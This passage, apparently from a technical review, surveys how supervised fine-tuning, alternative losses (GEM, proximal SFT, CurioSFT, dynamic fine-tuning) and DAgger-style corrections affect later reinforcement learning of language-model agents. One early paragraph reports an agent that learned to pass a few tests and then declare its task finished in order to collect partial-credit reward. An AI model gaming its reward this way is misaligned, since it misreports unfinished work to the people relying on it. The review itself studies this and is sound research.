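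A second analysis suggests why RL did not fill in the missing skills. GPT-5.4 labelled each benchmark run with the skills it contained, from a list of 60. Skills that were rare before RL usually stayed rare afterwards, and the same skills tended to appear together (the correlation between the patterns before and after RL was 0.83). There was a much larger change in which tasks used similar skills (correlation 0.27). Yao, Pang and colleagues conclude that RL mainly changes how an agent combines skills it already has. But the labels record only whether a skill appeared, so they would not show whether an agent became better at using it.

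The range of tasks mattered less during RL itself. An SFT agent solved 32.3 percent of about 300 held-out tasks. RL on eight kinds of task raised this to 53.9 percent, and RL on two of them, debugging and system administration, raised it to 49.2 percent. The agent trained on two kinds also improved on each of the other six kinds.

Narrow demonstrations may also make an agent more likely to exploit a flawed reward. In an earlier experiment, Yao, Pang and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. An agent that started from the narrow SFT model earned more reward during training while its benchmark scores fell, apparently because it learned to pass a few tests and then declare the task finished. Benchmark scores rose when the agent started from the diverse SFT model. But this comparison used the whole diverse collection, so the extra data may have contributed.

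### Training on the terminal's output

The usual SFT loss leaves out observations. In September 2026, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, put them back to see whether that would prepare a model better for RL. Their loss is

$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{actions}} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{observations}} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{N_{\text{actions}} + \lambda N_{\text{observations}}}$$

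where each $N$ is a number of tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the usual loss, and setting it to 1 gives every token equal weight. The model practises predicting what the terminal will return, although in use it never has to write that text.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal runs, in which observations make up about 45 percent of the tokens. Both versions of each model then went through the same GRPO training, with 16 attempts per task and no observation loss. The table shows results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each. Pass@1 is the average percentage of attempts that succeed.

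| Model and SFT loss | Pass@1 after SFT | Tasks solved after SFT | Pass@1 after RL | Tasks solved after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, actions only | 4.5 | 15 | 5.6 | 16 |
| 4B, actions and observations | 4.4 | 16 | 7.2 | 17 |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2 | 22 | 12.3 | 21 |
| 8B, actions and observations | 7.9 | 20 | 11.0 | 24 |

The larger model trained on observations started slightly behind the model trained only on actions. After RL, it solved 24 of the 89 tasks within 16 attempts (a pass@16 of 27.0 percent), compared with 21 (23.6 percent) for the model trained only on actions. It remained slightly less reliable on a single attempt.

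Three tasks out of 89 is a small lead. The standard errors, about 1.3 percentage points for each pass@16 score, account for chance variation between sampled attempts but not for differences between training runs. A test on 225 code-editing tasks, a type of task not included in either training stage, gives stronger support. After RL, the smaller model solved 13.9 percent on a single attempt if it had trained on observations and 9.7 percent if it had not, although the version trained on observations had been slightly worse before RL. For the larger model, the figures were 14.2 and 12.7 percent.

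Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trace the difference to the SFT stage. At first, learning to predict actions and learning to predict observations change the model's parameters in similar directions. Within 20 steps, these directions become almost unrelated, so training on actions alone no longer helps the model predict observations. By the end, the action-only model predicts the terminal's output worse than the original model did.

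They argue that joint training also leaves the policy less certain. After RL, the larger model had an average token entropy of 0.779 with observation training and 0.716 without it. The two versions were about equally certain how to begin a command, but the one trained on observations varied more in the later parts, where options and file paths usually appear. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine, a simulated computer. It tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes of memory until the machine started. The lower-entropy agents did not try this sequence in their runs.

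Several controls test simpler explanations:

- Training on observations first and actions afterwards gave no such advantage. After RL, the larger model solved 21 tasks, the same number as with actions only.
- Raising the action-only model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched solved no additional tasks.
- Pairing actions with observations from other runs lowered pass@1 after SFT from 7.9 to 3.7 percent, although it made the policy about as uncertain as correct pairing did.

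The observations therefore have to match the actions, and randomness alone is not enough. A second pass over the actions also left SFT scores almost unchanged, but Zhang, Makhija and colleagues report no RL results from that model, so the effect of longer training on later RL is still unknown. Language-model judges that were not told which method had produced each run found similar numbers of strategies per solved task, so the advantage came from solving more tasks.

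Vanishing advantages do not seem to explain these results. The two 8B runs reached the same training reward, so the action-only model had not run out of groups with nonzero advantages. It still solved fewer benchmark tasks than the other model.

RL also made both versions far less likely to repeat a command after an error. Before RL, the larger action-only model repeated exactly the same command 55.5 percent of the time and the version with observation training did so 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent for the original model. After RL, the rate was below 1 percent for both versions. An agent can therefore repeat itself heavily after imitation training and still vary enough between attempts for RL to correct the repetition.

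### SFT scores as a guide

If similar SFT scores can lead to different results after RL, choosing the model with the best SFT score may be a mistake. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 base models with various SFT losses and then applying the same RL to each. These are some of their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of logic puzzles solved on a single attempt:

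| SFT loss | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Only on tokens the model already finds likely | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary, with a weak KL penalty | 10.0 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary, with a strong KL penalty | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PEAR, one version | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| PEAR, another version | 20.0 | 45.0 |

After RL, the model with the best SFT score performed well below two models with lower SFT scores. A model trained with a weak KL penalty before RL had one of the best RL results, while one trained with a strong penalty had the worst. Staying close to the original model is therefore not sufficient, because the model also has to learn enough from the demonstrations to earn some reward.

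SFT scores still gave some indication of scores after RL. The correlation between the two was about 0.3 across all 12 versions of this model and about 0.5 across eight versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. Both figures are imprecise. Most scores are multiples of 1.25 percent, which suggests a test of only about 80 puzzles, so differences of less than 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

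Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that pass@128, which counts success over 128 attempts and so can reveal solutions that the model rarely produces, did not reliably predict the ranking after RL either. Their pass@128 figures are doubtful, however. The ordinary SFT model solved 27.5 percent of puzzles with eight attempts but only 20.0 percent with 128, and extra attempts on the same puzzles should not lower the score.

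*PEAR*, their own method, gives less weight to parts of a demonstration that lead somewhere the model itself would be unlikely to go. In its basic form, the weight of the token at position $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(x_j \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is its length and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose the expert followed command A with two tokens to which it gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the learner gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The product of the ratios is about 0.17, so the learner trains less on A. In practice, Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, because a product over thousands of tokens would otherwise become unstable.

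In the test where the RL puzzles came from a different collection, replacing ordinary SFT with PEAR raised the final score from 13.1 to 38.3 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 53.3 to 61.7 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the same demonstrations and RL training. This supports fitting demonstrations to the learner, but PEAR is not designed to keep a policy varied, and it can reduce the weight of an unfamiliar method that the learner would have benefited from practising.

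*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), an earlier paper by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, addresses narrow data more directly. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues' summary, repeated and uniform demonstrations raise scores after SFT but may leave less room for improvement in RL. A developer who compares only SFT scores would then favour data that makes RL less useful.

### A case where SFT first did harm

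In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on simple jigsaw puzzles. They cut a picture into two pieces, shuffled them and asked how the pieces had originally been arranged. They then tested whether the training had improved other visual skills, such as counting objects and judging distance. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which either reasoned in writing first or answered directly:

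| Training on puzzles | With reasoning | Direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| SFT only | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 58.9 | 69.9 |
| RL only | 60.9 | 73.2 |

Adding SFT before RL lowered the score on each of the four benchmarks in both columns. The averages fell by only 2.0 and 3.3 points, and the results come from one small model, but the drop is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in every comparison.

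SFT could add little here because the model already answered in a usable format, or quickly learned to, and guessing between two possible arrangements made it right about half the time. Wang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per puzzle, so if the guesses varied independently, about 99 percent of the groups would have contained both right and wrong answers from the start. SFT may even have reduced that variation by teaching the model to solve the easy puzzles every time, though the benchmark scores cannot confirm this. Terminal tasks are different because an agent cannot produce a working program half the time by guessing.

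## Can a different training loss keep alternatives open?

Many agents need SFT before RL can teach them anything, but if every label is A, the usual SFT loss keeps lowering the probability of B, C and D even after A is clearly the most likely choice. Developers can respond by changing either the demonstrations or the loss.

Two groups tried the obvious change, adding an entropy bonus to the loss, and got poor results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found that the resulting model put fragments such as "éhoFLICT" into ordinary sentences. Nearly all of the about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are wrong at any given point, and the bonus made too many of them more likely. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, found that a small bonus had almost no effect and a large one made some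 of the model's choices close to random. A moderate bonus left accuracy slightly below that of plain supervised fine-tuning.

### Pressing less on unlikely alternatives

Li, Chen and colleagues instead proposed GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation. For a demonstrated action $y$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = \sum_a q(a)\,\bigl[\log \pi(a) - \log \pi(y)\bigr], \qquad q(a) = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/\beta}}$$

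where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The distribution $q$ is a sharpened copy of the policy, which each training step treats as fixed. A step changes the score of action $a$ by $\eta(\mathbb{1}[a=y] - q(a))$. This is the plain SFT update with $q$ in place of $\pi$, and the two are identical when $\beta$ is 1. With a smaller $\beta$, unlikely actions lose less. The table shows the score changes for a label of A, with a step size of 1 and the value of 0.7 that Li, Chen and colleagues used for $\beta$:

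| Current probabilities | Loss | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Plain | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | GEM | +0.54 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | Plain | +0.100 | −0.070 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | GEM | +0.031 | −0.025 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

At first GEM protects only C and D, the two useless commands, and B does slightly worse than under the plain loss. B benefits later, when A dominates and the pressure on B drops to about a third. The pressure never reaches zero, so training on A indefinitely would still leave only A. If $\beta$ is 0, and only then, training stops as soon as A becomes the most likely command. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute GEM's greater diversity to sparse updates of this kind, which disturb less of what the model learned in pretraining.

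When the labels vary, GEM trains the model toward a distribution proportional to $p^{\beta}$, where $p$ is the distribution of the data. If the expert chooses A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the ideal GEM policy chooses A 64 percent of the time and B 36 percent, so its choices vary a little more than the expert's.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions and answers, using either GEM or plain SFT. Token entropy was higher after GEM, at 0.76 compared with 0.42. On a programming test, both models solved about 33 percent of the problems with one attempt, but within 100 attempts the GEM model solved 82.5 percent and the SFT model 75.5 percent. On school mathematics, the GEM model solved 91.1 percent of the problems within 16 attempts and the SFT model 88.8 percent. GEM also reduced forgetting, as scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3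 points, compared with 1.5 after plain SFT.

Some of GEM's gain from repeated attempts might come from randomness that any user could add by raising the sampling temperature. GEM aims for the same distribution as plain SFT, but sampled at a temperature of $1/\beta$, or about 1.43. Li, Chen and colleagues sampled both models at 0.6, where an ideal GEM model would behave like an ideal plain SFT model at 0.86. They argue that a higher temperature would also boost nonsensical tokens, but sampling both models at the same temperature doesn't test this.

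### Limiting each change

PPO has a clipping rule that stops any one update from changing an action's probability too much. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied the rule to demonstrations. Their method maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(r,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\bigr), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent snapshot of the model and the clip function keeps $r$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.28, a demonstrated token gets no further push once its probability is 28 percent above the snapshot's. A token at 0.30 can rise to about 0.38 before it has to wait for the next snapshot. If no step overshot the limit, a token would need 19 snapshots to rise from 0.01 to 0.9. The rule slows the approach to a single answer without changing the destination, because a repeated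 label still earns most at a probability of 1.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematical solutions and then gave them the same RL training on mathematics. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and seven others:

| Model and loss | Mathematics after SFT | Other tests after SFT | Mathematics after RL | Other tests after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain | 48.0 | 57.9 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
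| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal | 47.0 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain | 36.8 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, proximal | 35.9 | 59.3 | 41.8 | 62.0 |

Models trained with proximal SFT scored about a point lower in mathematics than those trained with plain SFT at first, but about a point higher after RL. Proximal SFT helped much more outside mathematics, mainly because the models kept following instructions. Qwen scored 73.9 on an instruction-following test before training, 54.4 after plain SFT and 73.0 after proximal SFT. On the same test, the gap was even larger for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which scored 50.6 after plain SFT and 88.5 after proximal SFT.

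Entropy dropped sharply after each pass over the data under plain SFT, but followed a smooth curve under proximal SFT and then stayed higher throughout RL. However, the plain runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high. When Zhu and colleagues cut that rate to a quarter of its value, plain SFT scored 68.9 on instruction following, closing more than three quarters of the gap, and lost less than a point on each of two competition mathematics tests. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of proximal SFT by lowering the learning rate of plain SFT.

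The protection also disappeared if a short warm-up of plain SFT came first. With this warm-up, Qwen's mathematics average rose to 48.2, but its instruction-following score fell to 55.1.

### A softened copy as a second teacher

*CurioSFT*, the method that Wang, Gu and colleagues developed after their trouble with the entropy bonus, keeps the expert's labels and adds a second teacher. This teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model itself, sampled at a raised temperature. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, the loss is

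$$L_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\tilde{\pi}_t(y_t)}\right)^2$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_t$ is the softened copy and $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. Because a higher temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, the second term resists overconfidence but still keeps nonsense at the bottom.

The temperature depends on how uncertain the copy already is. If its entropy at a position is $H_t$, the method aims to raise it by

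$$\Delta_t = \frac{0.5}{1 + e^{-2(H_t - 1.2)}}$$

with both quantities in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.1 gets a target increase of 0.05, and a very uncertain one with an entropy of 2.4 gets 0.46. A search then finds the temperature that produces the increase, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5. The idea is to leave names and numbers alone and encourage variety where several continuations are plausible.

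The temperature reaches its upper limit for the four commands, and the softened copy gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.14. B stays close to its original 0.30, but the two useless commands gain probability, because the model's own uncertainty does not show which of its alternatives work.

### Imitation as reinforcement learning with a skewed reward

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from the formula for RL. A policy gradient averages over the model's own choices and weights each by its reward:

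$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. SFT follows $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ for the demonstrated action $y$ and does not sample anything. But multiplying and dividing by $\pi(a)$ puts it into the same form:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[a = y]}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

SFT therefore acts like RL with a reward of $1/\pi(y)$ for matching the expert and nothing for any other action. The less likely the model thought the expert's action was, the larger this implicit reward becomes. *Dynamic fine-tuning* cancels the factor by multiplying the loss by the action's current probability:

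$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\text{sg}[\pi(y)]\,\log \pi(y)$$

The symbol $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. Since $\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\pi(y)$, the model now learns to raise the probability of the expert's action, where plain SFT raises its logarithm. The upward push on that action's score changes from $1-\pi(y)$ to $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Implicit reward under the plain loss | Push, plain loss | Push, dynamic fine-tuning |
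| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The plain loss pushes the unlikely token about ten times as hard as the likely one. After the correction, the loss pushes the likely token about nine times as hard as the unlikely one.

Wu and colleagues argue that the inverse probability makes SFT unstable and causes it to overfit rare tokens. Their algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove that SFT is flawed. A reward of 100 for a token with probability 0.01 would be a concern if the model had to find that token by sampling, because it would succeed only about once in 100 tries. SFT has the token in its data, so the rarity and the reward cancel, and the gradient on the token's logit never exceeds 1. Whether the model should learn unlikely tokens quickly depends on whether they are noise or what it needs to learn.

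### Protecting knowledge or sharpening preferences

Dynamic fine-tuning's correction changes what the model learns from an expert whose actions vary. Suppose half the labels are A and half are B, and the model initially gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.3. On average, a step of standard fine-tuning raises A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.20, which moves the two towards equality. A step of dynamic fine-tuning raises A's score by 0.06 and B's by 0.045, so the model's original preference for A grows.

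If the expert chooses A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the best policy under the corrected loss always chooses A, because this gives the expert's action an average probability of 0.70, while a policy that copies the 70/30 split gives it 0.58. Dynamic fine-tuning therefore lacks the logarithmic loss's main theoretical protection against narrowing.

Dynamic fine-tuning raised scores substantially in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.3 percent before fine-tuning, 23.6 percent after plain SFT and 37.2 percent after dynamic fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0, 6.3 and 11.0 percent. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which favours sharper models because they pick fewer stray tokens. On programming tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model averaged 57.6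 percent with plain SFT and 62.3 percent with dynamic fine-tuning.

They also found that training pushed token probabilities towards both extremes, and that the lowest-probability group included punctuation and connecting words. On factual questions, plain SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1 percent. Dynamic fine-tuning gives very little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which makes new facts hard to learn.

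Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, provide the clearest evidence of sharpening. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of data and compared one attempt with several. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt and then within 16 attempts for mathematics or ten for programming:

| Loss | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MBPP+ (programming) | HumanEval+ (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
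| No fine-tuning | 69.5 / 89.4 | 69.6 / 87.9 | 77.7 / 93.3 |
| Plain SFT | 51.6 / 85.8 | 57.1 / 81.5 | 58.3 / 88.5 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 40.1 / 62.2 | 68.2 / 70.8 | 66.0 / 71.5 |
| GEM | 47.9 / 85.8 | 54.3 / 82.6 | 55.8 / 86.3 |
| LP-SFT | 64.2 / 89.2 | 69.2 / 85.7 | 74.7 / 90.3 |

On the programming tests, dynamic fine-tuning beat plain SFT with one attempt but fell far behind with ten. The nine extra attempts added 24 and 30 points for plain SFT but only 3 and 6 points for dynamic fine-tuning, so the model trained with dynamic fine-tuning was mostly repeating itself. GEM scored about the same as plain SFT, without the clear advantage with many attempts that Li, Chen and colleagues had found on Llama.

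Wang, Bi and colleagues' own loss, LP-SFT, lets the label's probability grow freely but penalises changes in the ratios between the probabilities of the model's other likely tokens. As the probability of label A rises, those of B, C and D would stay close to 3:2:1, although their total could still shrink towards zero. LP-SFT beat the other losses on these tests, but the model without fine-tuning scored higher still in every column.

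Dynamic fine-tuning does not reliably protect prior knowledge either. Zhu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions. The model's instruction-following score fell from 73.9 to 47.3, lower than after plain SFT. Its scores on two competition mathematics tests stayed close to their original level of about 10 percent, while plain SFT raised them to 22 and 23 percent.

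*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Across eight models and 27 benchmarks, losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens worked better than the plain loss when the model was already strong in the area. These included one that directly maximises probability, as dynamic fine-tuning does. The plain loss worked better when the model was weak, and neither was consistently better in between.

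A token can also have a low probability for two different reasons. In an example from Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), the model may give "essentially" a low probability because "basically" would fit equally well, whereas a correct number in an answer may be unlikely because the model has the calculation wrong. Dynamic fine-tuning treats the two cases alike. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* instead proposes comparing the token's rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected from the model's overall uncertainty, and concentrating training on tokens that are unlikely because the model is wrong.

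### All four losses before the same RL training

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the four losses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They fine-tuned it on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then applied 500 steps of GRPO. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge and reasoning:

| Loss | Token entropy after SFT | Mathematics after SFT | Other tests after SFT | Mathematics after RL | Other tests after RL |
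| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No SFT | 0.15 | 21.2 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 58.2 |
| Plain SFT | 0.31 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 0.29 | 48.4 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 59.8 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 61.7 |

After RL, every alternative loss led to mathematics scores 0.7 to 5.0 points higher than plain SFT did. CurioSFT's lead is less certain than this overall pattern, because Wang, Gu and colleagues developed the method themselves and set its main threshold at the value where performance peaked. CurioSFT also raised the mathematics average after RL on two other models, from 51.7 to 54.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 35.1 to 37.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training step took about 25 percent longer with CurioSFT.

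Where the model is uncertain seems to matter more than its average entropy, which does not explain the ranking. GEM left the model with twice the entropy of proximal SFT but a slightly lower score after RL. Replacing CurioSFT's adjustable temperature with a fixed one raised entropy slightly, to 0.45, but worsened results after SFT on both groups of tests.

The table also complicates Wang, Gu and colleagues' account of SFT as a cause of entropy collapse, because plain SFT roughly doubled this model's entropy. Long worked solutions full of second thoughts may be less predictable than the short answers the original model gave.

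### From varied tokens to varied actions

These papers test their losses almost entirely on mathematics, programming and conversation, where the model usually writes one answer. They do not show how many different commands an agent would try in the same situation, and token entropy is a poor substitute for that count. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues, the uncertain tokens that CurioSFT encourages are often words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Zhu and colleagues found that their clipping rule acted most often on the same kind of word. More variety in such words may produce different reasoning that ends in the same command. In the board games, writing out reasoning usually made a model's moves less varied.

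CurioSFT could miss the point where an agent chooses its action. Once the agent has written that it should look in cabinet 1, the command "go to cabinet 1" is nearly certain, and CurioSFT protects nearly certain tokens as if they were facts. The agent chose earlier, in its reasoning, and there may be no single token where it did so.

Dynamic fine-tuning has the opposite problem when an agent needs to learn a new skill. If the model gives the first token of an unfamiliar installation command a probability of 0.01, the corrected loss shrinks the gradient for that token by a factor of 100. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments, SFT only on tokens to which the model already gave a high probability led to a much lower score after RL than ordinary SFT did, which suggests a similar risk.

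The four losses also contain no information about which alternatives work. The original model gives the useful command B a probability of 0.3 and the useless command C 0.2, so a loss that preserves their relative probabilities will keep some of both. Demonstrations that include B, or a reward for finishing the task, can teach the model to distinguish them.

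## Does it help to train on situations the agent reaches itself?

If every recorded expert arrives at the sink with the knife, an agent can't learn from those recordings what to do when it arrives with a fork, whichever loss is used. A developer can instead let the agent make the mistake, then train it on what an expert would do next.

### Asking the expert at every step

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

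1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the learner reached, the expert names the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

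For example, when the learner stands at the sink with the fork, the expert might answer "go to countertop 2", where the knife is. The learner's mistake stays in the history but never becomes a label. The expert can also take some turns in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger limits compounding errors because the learner practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The method assumes that the expert can answer in any situation and can recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake ruins the rest of the run even for the expert, DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. In the original experiments, the expert was a human for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

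A stronger language model can continue any history, so it can always serve as the expert. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer's post for Scale AI, describes the practical difficulties. DAgger collects the expert's actions one at a time without carrying them out, so a developer can't run a program's tests to check whether they would have led to a solution. The expert also has to process the long history again at every turn.

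### Letting the expert finish the run

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by switching models only once per run. The learner starts the run, and at a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, the expert model takes over and finishes it. The expert receives the learner's history in the expert's usual format, with no indication that another model produced it. Lauffer and colleagues keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, and they train the learner only on the expert's turns.

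Their learner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already copied 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Further training of the 32B model | Problems solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
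| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4 |
| Corrected runs, with the learner's own turns as labels too | 31.8 |

Replacing a third of the expert's full runs with corrected ones, while keeping the total almost the same, helped the model solve 20 more problems. Part of that gain could be due to chance. A published model trained only on expert runs, about 5,000 of them, also complicates the comparison, because Lauffer and colleagues measured its score at 36.4 percent, while its developers reported 40.2 percent.

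The last two rows of the table show how easily bad habits enter the data. The filter removed only 45 runs, in which an agent had repeated the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. All of those runs had passed their tests, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Training the 32-billion-parameter model entirely on its own successful runs made it much worse. In mathematics, by contrast, models had learned well from their own correct answers.

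Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far learners drift from the expert they were trained to copy. They converted the histories of repeated runs on ten problems into numerical representations and compared the learners' with the expert's at each turn. The distance rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and then kept growing. Some of that drift may be harmless, since a learner's history can also differ because it is solving the problem in another way.

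DAgger itself can work for language agents too. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, choose at random on each turn whether the learner or the teacher acts, and the teacher supplies a label either way. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. They trained two Qwen3 models with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model as teacher, and tested them on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems:

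| Training | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Teacher takes over partway | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger solved 12 or 13 more problems than the runner-up, and the methods rank in the same order for both models, so its lead is less likely to be luck. GRPO is a weak comparison here because it trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods used 2,338.

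In situations that the 4-billion-parameter learner reached itself, its divergence from the teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under SFT, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Long training on the teacher's runs therefore made the learner less like the teacher in these situations than it had been earlier in training.

### Useful steps in failed runs

Keeping only successful runs skews the data towards easy tasks, because those are the ones experts solve. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 solved only about 35 percent of their WebShop training tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GPT-4's successful runs and then on the agent's own, but about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed stayed unsolved.

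In many of these tasks, the agent needed to click "Next" to see more products or go back to the search page, but it bought something unsuitable from the first page instead. GPT-4's failed runs often contained the missing click and failed for another reason, so discarding those runs had removed useful actions from the training data.

Lan and colleagues find those actions by restarting the agent from five evenly spaced points in each expert run. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point probably helped, so they become training data along with the agent's successful finish. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. If a later restart then succeeds, the agent learns the expert's recovery but not the mistake.

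| Training of Llama 3 8B | WebShop (%) | SciWorld (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All expert runs, including failures | 37.2 | 53.0 |
| Successful expert runs only | 46.4 | 61.0 |
| Successful expert runs and the agent's own successes | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| The same, with useful steps from failed runs | 58.4 | 68.5 |

The last two rows used the same number of attempts per task. Imitating whole failed runs hurt performance, so the gain came from selecting the right parts of them. Adding failed runs by the weaker GPT-3.5, with more attempts, raised the WebShop score to 62.0 percent. A larger share of the agent's successes also involved "Next" or "Back", direct evidence that it had learned actions the successful demonstrations rarely taught.

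If a single restart succeeds by luck, the method can credit steps that did nothing. It also requires being able to return the environment to any earlier state, which is possible in a simulated shop but usually not on a live website.

### Trying other actions without a reward

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train agents without an expert on call or a score. At each step of an expert's recording, the agent proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens. An agent booking a flight might enter an invalid date and see the error message, which a clean recording would never contain.

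They use these outcomes in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the result of each action before ordinary SFT on the expert's choices. This is similar to training on observations in expert recordings, but the agent also learns from the results of actions the expert did not choose. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trains on the explanation together with that action. For instance, if the expert buys a $15 blue shirt, the explanation might be that the $30 red one exceeds the buyer's $20 limit.

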